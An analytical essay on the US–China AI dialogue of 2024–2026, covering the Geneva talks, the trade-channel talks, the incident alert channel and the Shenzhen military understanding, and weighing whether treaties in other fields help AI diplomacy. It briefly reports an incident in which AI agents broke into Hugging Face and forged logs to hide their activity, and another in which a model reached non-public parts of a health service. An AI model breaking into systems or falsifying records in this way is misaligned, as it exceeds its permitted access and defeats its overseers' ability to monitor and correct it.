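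The peace declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin left out Ukraine, Iran and Taiwan. Leaving disputes out of a text makes it easier to agree on, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to limit their weapons. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) contrasts the declaration with the statement from Reagan and Gorbachev's 1987 summit, which named Afghanistan, where Soviet troops were fighting. Reagan and Gorbachev signed a missile treaty at the same summit.

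## The US–China AI talks of 2024 to 2026 as a test

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the latest in a series of US–China talks that began in Geneva in May 2024. These talks are the closest thing to a direct test of whether cooperation in other fields helps with AI, because they involve the two countries that matter most and took place while those countries' cooperation on climate, health and nuclear weapons mostly shrank.

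### What each view predicts

Each view implies something about when the two governments would start talking about AI, which officials would do it and what they would discuss.

| View | When the talks start | Who runs them | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust carries over | After years of good conduct on climate, health or arms | Officials who know each other from those fields | Promises that are hard to check |
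| Functional spillover | When an agreement elsewhere stops working without rules on AI | The bodies in charge of that agreement | The AI problems that affect that field |
| Channels carry over | When the governments need to talk soon and already have a working channel | The people who staff that channel | Whatever the channel can carry, such as warnings |
| Interests in AI decide | When AI becomes dangerous or valuable enough to both | Anyone with the leaders' confidence | Dangers to both countries, but not either side's lead |

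Those two views are compatible, because interests could determine whether governments talk while existing channels determine who does the talking. The talks therefore mainly test whether trust or functional spillover added anything. That test is easy to pass, because nobody wrote these predictions down in 2023 and it is tempting to word them to fit what happened.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. They restored military talks and cooperation on drugs at the same meeting, so the AI talks were part of a general repair of relations.

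American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A White House technology director and a State Department envoy led the American side, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Neither government put its arms control specialists in charge, which is weak evidence against the idea that people trained in nuclear diplomacy carry their habits into AI. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

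On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said so together. The statement required very little of either country, because the United States had declared the same policy for its own forces in 2022 and neither government is known to want a machine to make that decision. In Kydd's terms, an untrustworthy state would have agreed to it as readily as a trustworthy one. As late as July 2026, Asia Society called the statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

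The Geneva channel and the envoy's post both ended when Trump returned to office. A new president and a tariff war are enough to explain why the talks lapsed. Asia Society mainly blames the fact that general diplomats and White House aides ran them, with no institution behind them that had both technical knowledge of the most advanced models and authority over those models. This was probably a minor reason, because the channel that replaced Geneva has produced more so far, even though it belongs to the US Treasury, which has little experience of evaluating AI models.

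### The trade negotiators take over

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one. Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but by July Washington had not issued a matching statement.

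China seems to have been keener on the talks than the United States through the summer. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported for Reuters on 4 September that Chinese officials kept stressing the AI talks in meetings with the Americans and wanted them to be a major result of the leaders' next summit. A US Treasury spokesperson was still saying that the two sides "may meet in October".

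On Sunday 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Greer said export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment were not part of the talks, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen them.

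The officials already knew each other from tariff negotiations. In May 2025 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to end a trade war, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* named He, Bessent and Greer as the leads for the talks that would follow. Sixteen months later the same three were discussing AI. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry describes a first AI dialogue held "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", during the eighth round of those consultations.

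### The incident channel

Late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. China's State Council confirmed the dialogue and the channel the next day.

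The two governments issued separate announcements instead of a joint text, and the wording differs slightly. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI" in its English version. The Americans promised the next exchange "by" November 2026, while the Chinese promised it "in" November (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). These differences are trivial, but governments copying a tested text from another field would not have produced them.

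Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. For example, in June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed records tied to individual patients. If the service had been Chinese, it would be unclear from what has been published so far whether Washington had to send an alert.

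At the summit, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese state television, cited in Sputnik's *Chinese, US Military to Sign Memorandum on Strengthening Contacts in Crisis* (2026), reported that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on this as soon as possible. On 2 and 3 November, defence officials met in Washington for the fourth session of a working group on crisis communication. They discussed additional channels, according to the US account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). In its own account, reported in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), the Chinese defence ministry stressed avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation.

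Neither account mentions AI. The military group seems better suited to handling an AI alert, because the worst outcome would be for one side to mistake a malfunctioning system for an attack. The governments instead seem to be building two separate lines of communication, one run by trade officials and the other by military officers. Schmitter calls this pattern spill-around.

### Shenzhen, and the round due in November

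It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, the governments had still not announced a separate date for it. A week earlier, Bessent had told an audience in New York that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. China's public summary of the plans did not list those subjects. The two governments may count Shenzhen as the November round, or they may have met quietly or let the date pass without meeting.

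What did come out of Shenzhen was an understanding on military AI. The public account of it comes mainly from Bessent, who described it on the American channel CNBC the next day. In the remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he gives three versions of what Trump and Xi agreed:

- humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes;
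- AI should not be autonomous in major military actions;
- nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

These rules are quite different. A drone that picks its own target halfway through a battle would break the first but comply with the last, because a human launched the operation. Until the governments publish a text, it is safest to assume the weakest rule.

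On Monday 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think the new curbs and an unfinished tariff deal threaten the fragile détente. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

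### Whether the talks needed trust from climate and health

Trump agreed to AI talks with China four months after the United States left the WHO and nearly two years after Beijing suspended the nuclear talks. If AI talks required trust built through cooperation on climate, health or arms control, they should not have started then.

How far this should change anyone's mind depends on how strong a claim they began with. Take a person who gives a 50% chance to the claim that such trust is necessary. They might think that AI talks had a 10% chance of starting in a year like 2026 if the claim is true, and a 40% chance if it is false. After the talks start, they should give the claim only 20%. But most advocates say that cooperation elsewhere helps, not that it is necessary. If talks had a 30% chance of starting in a bad year on that milder claim, against 40% if cooperation elsewhere makes no difference,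 belief in it should fall only from 50% to about 43%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

A comparison with 2024 counts a little more strongly against the trust view. The two governments were cooperating on climate that year, but their AI talks produced only one meeting with no successor and, six months later, one sentence about nuclear weapons. In 2026, without that climate cooperation, they agreed to a standing dialogue, an alert channel and a broader military understanding. Two cases can't prove much, especially since the second involved a different US president and far more capable AI.

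Defenders of that view can reasonably reply that the governments have so far agreed only to talk, to warn each other and to observe a rule that neither wants to break. None of this requires one side to rely on the other's good faith, so it can't show whether trust would matter for limits on AI development. They could also argue that better relations on climate or health would have shortened the gap of more than two years between Geneva and Manhattan. That is possible, but the trade war of 2025 is a more obvious cause of the delay, and the dialogue resumed after a trade truce, without any revival of climate or health work.

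The talks give less support to functional spillover. No trade agreement was about to fail because it lacked AI rules, and the negotiators kept chips, the most obvious link between AI and trade, out of the discussion.

### How much credit the trade channel deserves

The reuse of the trade channel is the clearest evidence for any of the views. The governments wanted an AI dialogue before a summit in late September, and their trade officials already met regularly and could reach both leaders. They put AI on the agenda of the eighth trade round and agreed on a result within five days of Bessent's proposal. Setting up a new body would almost certainly have taken longer.

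However, this is little evidence that cooperation on pandemics or climate would help AI agreements. The channel came out of a tariff war, and its first purpose was to stop the two countries from damaging each other's economies. Downs and Jones expected conduct in trade to affect a country's reputation more widely than conduct under environmental treaties, and Schmidt found stronger effects from broken economic agreements than from broken environmental ones. The talks fit that pattern, although it isn't clear that a reputation carried over from trade to AI, as the meeting format did.

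The link between the trade talks and the AI talks may also have been Bessent himself, more than the channel. Asia Society writes that he has a long-standing interest in AI and that the president had put him in charge of the trade negotiations from which the AI dialogue emerged. It warned that his small staff would be stretched, because the Treasury does not usually have a major role in AI. China's choice of lead may not have been automatic either. Before the talks, an anonymous source told Chen that He Lifeng could lead the Chinese side, but that Beijing might consider alternatives such as Ding Xuexiang, who sits on the Communist Party's top committee and coordinates technology policy. If the dialogue ends when Bessent leaves office, that will suggest it depended on his access to Trump.

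Relying on trade officials is risky because a new tariff war could end the AI dialogue along with everything else on the agenda. The tariff truce was due to expire on 10 November, and the two sides extended it by only two months. Bessent said in September that China was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of farm goods other than soybeans, and US officials said that deliveries of rare earths were also falling short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). But trade was the one large subject that Beijing left alone when it suspended climate and military talks in 2022, so AI may be safer alongside trade than alongside climate.

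Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, also unofficially sounded out Chinese counterparts on the American proposals. He co-chairs a "Track II" dialogue on AI, meaning regular talks between people who hold no government post. This is good evidence that standing contacts are useful, but the dialogue was set up to discuss AI, so it is not spillover from another field.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing AI dialogue informed by the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But Beijing cancelled the maritime talks, among others, in 2022, which weakens the case for using them as a model. The two governments have published too little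 about their AI talks for anyone to tell whether they followed this model.

### From nuclear weapons to major military decisions

The Lima statement covered the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Shenzhen understanding apparently covers major military operations in general. The first seems to have helped lead to the second. Officials on both sides already had a sentence that their leaders had accepted, and widening it is easier than starting from nothing, particularly for China, since Xi had personally agreed to the original.

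The sequence could also be a coincidence. Keeping a human in charge is the most obvious thing for two nuclear powers to say about military AI. It is a focal point in Schelling's sense even without a precedent, so they might well have said it in 2026 without Lima. The Trump administration also has little reason to build on something Biden signed.

If Lima was a precedent, the later version is less clear. "No machine decides to use a nuclear weapon" is clear because everybody knows what using a nuclear weapon is. "Major" military action is a matter of degree, so each side can decide for itself what counts. The same vagueness weakened the attempt to spare civilians from bombing in the Second World War. Since neither version has any verification, the looser wording makes the second easier to sign and to break.

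### Other explanations

AI systems alarmed both governments in 2026. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and forged logs to hide their activity. China's cyberspace regulator later warned publicly about extreme risks of losing control of AI. On this account, incidents had a small part of the effect on AI that Chernobyl had on nuclear safety.

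The Hugging Face attack can't have caused the decision to talk, because Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in mid-May, two months before it. The attack could easily have shaped the agenda, which by September included AI-directed cyberattacks and a system of alerts. A more likely cause of the original decision is Mythos, a model that Anthropic released in April and that showed unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Mythos raised concern at a high level in both countries. It also quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, who wants talks as a form of "self-preservation" because they show Washington where Chinese AI is heading. Her argument doesn't depend on trust, since it would apply even if the United States were certain that China would cheat.

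Another explanation is that leaders who keep meeting need things to announce. Nearly every step so far came at a summit or just before one: California in 2023, Lima in 2024, then Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. The Geneva talks are the exception, but leaders had ordered them at a summit. The pattern held under both Biden and Trump, so Trump's warmth towards Xi can't fully explain it, although four planned meetings in one year created an unusual number of deadlines. Summits explain when these steps happened better than why they were about AI. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that the Washington summit also produced two pandas for a US zoo and a Chinese promise to buy American coal, which the leaders could have announced without any step on AI.

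CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* suggests that Beijing also had economic motives: it wanted to prolong the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. An AI dialogue might keep Washington engaged without requiring China to concede much. But if China had mainly wanted access to chips, it should have lost interest when Greer excluded them in September, or at least when the Commerce Department tightened the rules in November. Xi still met Trump three days later and, by Bessent's account, agreed to the military understanding. Either Beijing valued the AI talks for themselves or it valued the wider truce enough to put up with the new rules. The talks so far don't show which.

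Trade, AI and military communications all moved forward together, which points to a common cause, as in the made-up example of good and bad years. The military working group revived its agenda at the same time as the others, even though it does not report to Bessent. My best guess is that most of what happened can be explained by a general thaw, the trade truce that was both a cause and a sign of it, and a sudden fear of AI-driven cyberattacks. This explanation does not depend on cooperation over climate or health.

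### What the talks have not produced

The governments have not agreed to any limits on the training, abilities or release of AI systems, or to any way of checking each other's activities. EconoTimes found no public information on who will staff the incident channel, what either side must report or what should happen after an alert.

That is less than several people hoped for when the dialogue began. Chris McGuire, who worked on the subject in the Biden administration, wanted agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, expected no arms control but thought the talks could set up a crisis mechanism with defined red lines. Brookings objects to McGuire's approach because it would turn an exchange about risk into a negotiation over commitments. The outcome so far is closer to Brookings' position than to McGuire's,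 since the talks have not produced even the red lines Triolo thought possible.

Neither government seems to be in a hurry to go further. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not be allowed to "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). At a G20 meeting, China signed a set of American-backed principles that discourage governments from writing rules specifically for AI. The two countries may therefore agree most readily on not regulating AI.

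### Records that would show which explanation is right

Historians will eventually have better evidence than press statements, because the preparatory papers for the May 2026 summit should show which side proposed an AI dialogue, when, and what reason it gave. A Chinese proposal from before April would be evidence against Mythos as the cause, while an American one written in the weeks after Mythos's release would be strong evidence for it.

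Minutes of the September talks, or interviews with participants, could settle why AI was assigned to trade officials. It would help to know whether anyone considered the State Department or the military working group, and whether the AI talks would have waited if Bessent and He had not already been meeting. If any minister close to Trump could have filled the role, the trade channel deserves less credit than it seems to.

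Staff lists would be the most direct test for the fields that advocates care about. If officials who had worked on the climate talks, on disease control or at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers also helped draft the alert procedure, that would be evidence that experience carries over, even though the governments' trust in each other did not. Early drafts of the Shenzhen understanding would show whether anyone started from the Lima sentence.

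How the two governments use the channel will also be informative. Regular test messages would show that somebody is on duty. An alert about a failure that the sender could have kept secret would be evidence of good faith, because a government that meant to exploit the other would be unlikely to send it.

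## How far AI is a reason to support agreements in other fields

A foundation or foreign ministry has to assign its money and staff now, without yet knowing why the US–China AI talks began. Suppose it is choosing between helping to finish the pandemic treaty and working directly on AI diplomacy. Supporters of the treaty can argue that it would also help with AI, so the choice depends partly on how large that extra benefit is.

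### The case for counting the benefit

If an AI agreement could prevent a catastrophe, even a small, indirect increase in the chance of reaching that agreement is very valuable. Pursuing this benefit also takes no extra work, since people working on a pandemic treaty would do much the same things if AI didn't exist.

Work in other fields can continue when AI diplomacy stalls. In 2025, the United States and China had no official AI dialogue, but WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement. A diplomat who has spent fifteen years on infectious disease may also be far more useful in health talks than in a negotiation about computer chips.

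The argument about blocked AI diplomacy is weaker now that the two governments have set up an AI dialogue. The other arguments are sound, but they show only that the benefit takes little effort to get and might matter, so it could still be tiny.

### A rough estimate

Suppose a project raises the chance of a treaty in another field by 2 percentage points, perhaps by paying for technical advice to hesitant delegations, and the treaty would raise the chance of an AI agreement by 1 point. The project then raises the chance of an AI agreement by 2% of 1 point, or 0.02 points, which is one extra agreement for every 5,000 such projects. A project that costs the same but works directly on an AI agreement, and adds 0.1 points, would raise that chance five times as much.

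These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The multiplication is still worth doing because people easily forget it. Someone who says a treaty would help with AI is talking about the full 1 point, but a funder who pays for the project gets only a fiftieth of that.

The 1 point is also an average. It might come from a 90% chance that the treaty does nothing for AI and a 10% chance that it adds 10 points. The estimate already includes the possibility of a large effect, so adding it again would count it twice.

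| Change in the assumptions | Treaty project adds | Direct project adds | Better for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 points | 0.1 points | Direct, by 5 times |
| The treaty raises the chance of an AI agreement by 6 points | 0.12 | 0.1 | Treaty, slightly |
| The project raises the chance of the treaty by 12 points | 0.12 | 0.1 | Treaty, slightly |
| The direct project has very little influence | 0.02 | 0.01 | Treaty, by 2 times |
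| A major party has a 10% chance of leaving the treaty, which would cost 4 points | 0.01 | 0.1 | Direct, by 10 times |

An effect of 6 points is hard to believe for health or climate, given how weakly environmental treaties affected security cooperation in Schmidt's data. A project that adds 12 points to a treaty's chances is more plausible if the timing is right. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports that one of the accord's architects warned about delays. A government that could broker a compromise before the May 2027 deadline might raise the accord's chances by 12 points, but a foundation probably couldn't.

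If the result reverses, the most likely reason is that direct work achieves almost nothing. A handful of people close to two leaders run the AI talks, and an outsider may have no way to reach them. Craig Mundie's unofficial soundings show that some outsiders can reach them, but a small foundation with no contacts in either capital might reasonably put its own figure for direct work at 0.01 points or lower.

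### What the treaty is worth by itself

The comparison so far counts only the benefits for AI and leaves out the treaty's main purpose, which is to prevent pandemics. Let an AI agreement be worth 100 units and the pandemic treaty *T* units. The treaty project is worth 2% of *T* plus 0.02% of 100, or 0.02*T* + 0.02. The direct project is worth 0.1% of 100, or 0.1. The treaty project is therefore worth more if *T* is greater than 4, which is only 4% of the value of an AI agreement.

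| Value of the treaty by itself | Treaty project | Direct project | AI's share of the treaty project's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 9% |

AI makes up a large share of the case for the treaty only when the treaty isn't worth much by itself, and then the funder should choose the direct project. With these numbers, whenever AI supplies more than a fifth of the reason for supporting the treaty, direct work is better. The fifth is simply 0.02 divided by 0.1, so it would change with the estimates. (It also assumes that the direct project has no value outside AI.)

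COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, so a good pandemic treaty plausibly passes the 4% test. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone might disagree. Either way, most of the argument for the treaty should be about pandemics.

### Timing

A treaty in another field can help an AI agreement only if the treaty comes early enough. WHO's members set up a body to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement in December 2021. It held 13 formal rounds and finished a text on 16 April 2025, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025). The World Health Assembly adopted the text that May, three years and five months after the decision to negotiate.

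Opposition wasn't the main cause of the delays that followed. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement* (2025) reports that 124 countries voted for the agreement in committee, none voted against and 11 abstained, including Russia. PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025) explains that the annex on sharing pathogens was due at the 2026 Assembly, but governments now aim for May 2027. Countries can begin to sign and ratify the agreement after that. Like the Pandemic Agreement, the high seas treaty needed 60 ratifications, and it reached them two years after opening for signature. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would come into force around mid-2029, seven and a half years after governments decided to negotiate it.

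That would be quick compared with the high seas treaty, which took almost 20 years to negotiate. The University of Sydney's *Too many cooks spoil the treaty* (2026) contrasts this treaty with the attempt to regulate plastics, which has not succeeded, and puts much of the blame on the need for consensus and states' short-term economic interests.

Forecasts for advanced AI range from next year to the 2040s:

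- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that in 2027 a company will probably be able to replace its human AI researchers with AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown.
- Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.
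- The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, as he says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).
- Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. In the same debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance before 2029 above 50%.

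These people are forecasting different things, and they belong to a fairly small circle that follows AI closely. Still, the recent record gives no reason to assume that they tend to overestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most were too low. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. However, 18 months of results are weak evidence about 2040.

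To work out roughly how timing affects the estimate, suppose that a direct project starts to help in 2028, the Pandemic Agreement in 2029, and a new treaty that takes as long as the Pandemic Agreement in 2034. The percentages below are guesses at the chance that governments will still have time to make a useful AI agreement at each of those dates. The short forecasts are close to Kokotajlo's and the long ones to Erdil's.

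| | Short forecasts | Long forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct project (2028) | 0.1 × 50% = 0.05 points | 0.1 × 90% = 0.09 points |
| Pandemic Agreement (2029) | 0.02 × 40% = 0.008 | 0.02 × 80% = 0.016 |
| New treaty (2034) | 0.02 × 15% = 0.003 | 0.02 × 65% = 0.013 |

Moving from short to long forecasts makes the new treaty more than four times as valuable for AI, but less than doubles the value of the direct project. Longer forecasts therefore strengthen the case for indirect work, especially slow work. Even with long forecasts, though, the direct project does about seven times as much as the new treaty.

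The table may understate the value of treaties, since officials start to meet and learn about each other long before an agreement comes into force. It may also overstate it, because goodwill fades if nobody maintains it, as happened with the American health offices in China. A treaty from 2034 would therefore not necessarily help in 2040. Direct work can also go out of date. For example, a definition of a dangerous AI system written in 2026 might be useless by 2030.

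### Technical work that rivals could share

"Direct work on AI diplomacy" sounds vague next to a treaty with a text and a deadline, but there are specific projects to choose from. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine research that countries such as the United States and China could do together. They ask whether working on a subject with a rival would

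- advance the most capable AI in general, including dangerous abilities;
- help the rival catch up or get ahead;
- reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks;
- give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

They apply these criteria to four areas:

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival | Reveals secrets | Allows harm |
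|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations of AI models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols carry the least risk because writing down what everyone already knows reveals nothing new. Evaluations are riskier. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers try to draw out its best performance, and the same techniques can make the model more useful. Telling language models to "think step by step" began as one such technique and greatly improved their results on many tasks. People can use shared computers to run safety experiments, but also to build harmful systems.

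Verification methods can be fairly safe because they only need to confirm a claim one side has already made, such as how much computation a training run used. But inspectors might learn about a data centre's security while inside, and a rival might build a flaw into the tools that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

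The researchers used their own judgement to rate only the risks of cooperation, and left its benefits to later research. An area can be safe because nothing important happens in it, and this could well be true of protocols. Verification is more likely to matter, because in the earlier worked example it did far more than goodwill to make restraint worthwhile. The ratings also predate Mythos, and governments probably guard their tests of hacking ability more closely now than in April 2025.

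Some protocol work is useful immediately. Bucknall and colleagues propose a common definition of an AI incident, with rules on which incidents are serious enough to report, what information to report, and to whom. The US–China alert channel lacks both the definition and the rules. A funder could pay American and Chinese experts to draft them this winter, and the officials running the channel could decide whether to adopt the draft.

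### The Joint Verification Experiment

The paper's main historical example of technical cooperation between rivals is an experiment in which the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear explosions. In 1974 they had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. By 1987 they still had not ratified it because they disagreed about how to verify it.

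The United States preferred to measure nuclear tests with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb, the shock wave crushes the cable, and they calculate the power of the explosion from how fast the cable shortens. To use this method on Soviet tests, Americans had to be at the Soviet test site. In 1987 both governments sent specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. They decided to settle the argument by setting off one explosion in each country and having both sides measure both explosions.

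This required unusual openness. An American official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Complete Historic Visit to U.S. Nuclear Site* that teams of up to 40 people would have to stay at the other country's test site for up to 60 days. Each side brought its own instruments. The Soviets let the Americans use an American drilling rig at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The Nevada test cost $25 million, and its only purpose was to demonstrate the measurements.

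The leaders had agreed on the experiment in December 1987, and the teams completed it nine months later, carrying out the Nevada test on 17 August 1988 and the Soviet one on 14 September. In a statement that day (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House said that CORRTEX had proved effective and unintrusive and that Moscow should now accept its routine use. The comparison made it possible to agree on a verification protocol, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

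The experiment does not prove that technical cooperation makes rivals agree. The James Martin Center calls it a product of the thaw that followed Gorbachev's rise to power, and the leaders signed the 1987 missile treaty at the same summit. Both governments had also promised long before to respect the 150-kiloton limit, so ratification committed them to little that was new. But better relations alone could not have settled whether CORRTEX worked. The experiment addressed the dispute that was holding up the treaty, so its contribution is much easier to trace than a climate agreement's contribution to an AI agreement.

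It seems to have built some trust too. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought the personal contact with American nuclear physicists mattered more than the measurements. Another Soviet participant, Evgeny Avrorin, remembered an American saying he could no longer imagine the two countries starting a war. People who took part in something historic tend to think well of it, but the laboratories also kept working together after the Soviet Union collapsed.

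In an AI version, an American team and a Chinese team might each train a small, harmless model at an agreed data centre while the other team estimates how much computation the training used. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a related project, a shared computer cluster that would also be used to test verification tools. Neither side would have to show the other its best models.

Such a test would leave the hardest problem unsolved, because measuring a declared training run doesn't help inspectors find a secret one. By contrast, instruments abroad could detect large nuclear tests anywhere. The Soviet and American teams also had an agreed limit to verify, and there is none for AI. Before governments decide whether they want a limit, the experiment could show that one can be verified, which would be useful but less than the 1988 teams achieved.

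### Which other fields are closest to AI

Some funders can't work on AI directly, and others will support another field anyway and want to know which part of it would help most. Four features make it more likely that work outside AI would serve an AI agreement. It should involve the same governments, and preferably the same officials. It should produce checks that inspectors could reuse, or a crisis channel that already works. By these tests, roughly in order:

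| Work | Same governments | Same officials | Checks that AI could reuse | Crisis channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China military crisis communications | Yes | No, but they would handle a military AI incident | No | Yes |
| US–China trade talks | Yes | Yes | Perhaps customs checks on chips | No |
| US–China notice of missile launches | Yes | Probably not | Few | It would create one |
| US–China limits on nuclear weapons | Yes | Probably not | Inspection procedures | Possibly |
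| Pandemic Agreement | China but not the US | No | Rules on access to genetic data | For disease only |
| UN climate talks | China but not the US | No | Reporting and scientific assessment | No |

The trade talks have the clearest link to AI, since the same officials run both. A US–China Board of Trade began operating in the week of the September summit, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). But tariffs on tens of billions of dollars of goods already give both governments plenty of reason to keep meeting, so a foundation would add little. Military crisis communications seem a better choice, because the memorandum both sides promised is still unfinished and experts could propose how it should deal with AI.

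The Pandemic Agreement does badly on the first test. WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) records that China sent Vice Premier Liu Guozhong to address the Assembly that adopted it. But Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told the same Assembly by video that "we're not going to participate in that", according to UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge* (2025). A funder who wants the pandemic talks to help with AI should focus on who may use pathogens' genetic sequences, since AI could help turn them into weapons. Ramakrishnan reports that the working group had already asked for a discussion paper for its October meetings on which sequence databases WHO might recognise.

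Even in a field close to AI, a project adds little if it can hardly make an agreement more likely. Suppose that nuclear limits between Washington and Beijing would raise the chance of an AI agreement by 5 points, but that a project could raise the chance of those limits by only 0.2 points. The project would then raise the chance of an AI agreement by 0.01 points, half as much as the pandemic project. If an agreement to give notice of missile launches would raise that chance by 2 points, and a project could make the notice agreement 3 points more likely, the gain would be 0.06 points, the largest of the three but still less than the direct project's 0.1.

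### Competition for negotiators' time

Other treaties may also take time and attention away from AI. Lawyers have complained of "treaty congestion" since the 1990s. Saylor Academy's *What Future for International Environmental Law?* quotes Edith Brown Weiss, a law professor at Georgetown University, who said that taking part in the many separate forums and secretariats places a "severe demand on local capacity". Hicks (1999) wrote in *Treaty Congestion in International Environmental Law* that there were about three dozen multilateral environmental agreements in 1972 and more than 900 legal instruments by the late 1990s. The later figure includes non-binding texts and any agreement with an important environmental clause, so the true growth was smaller, though still large.

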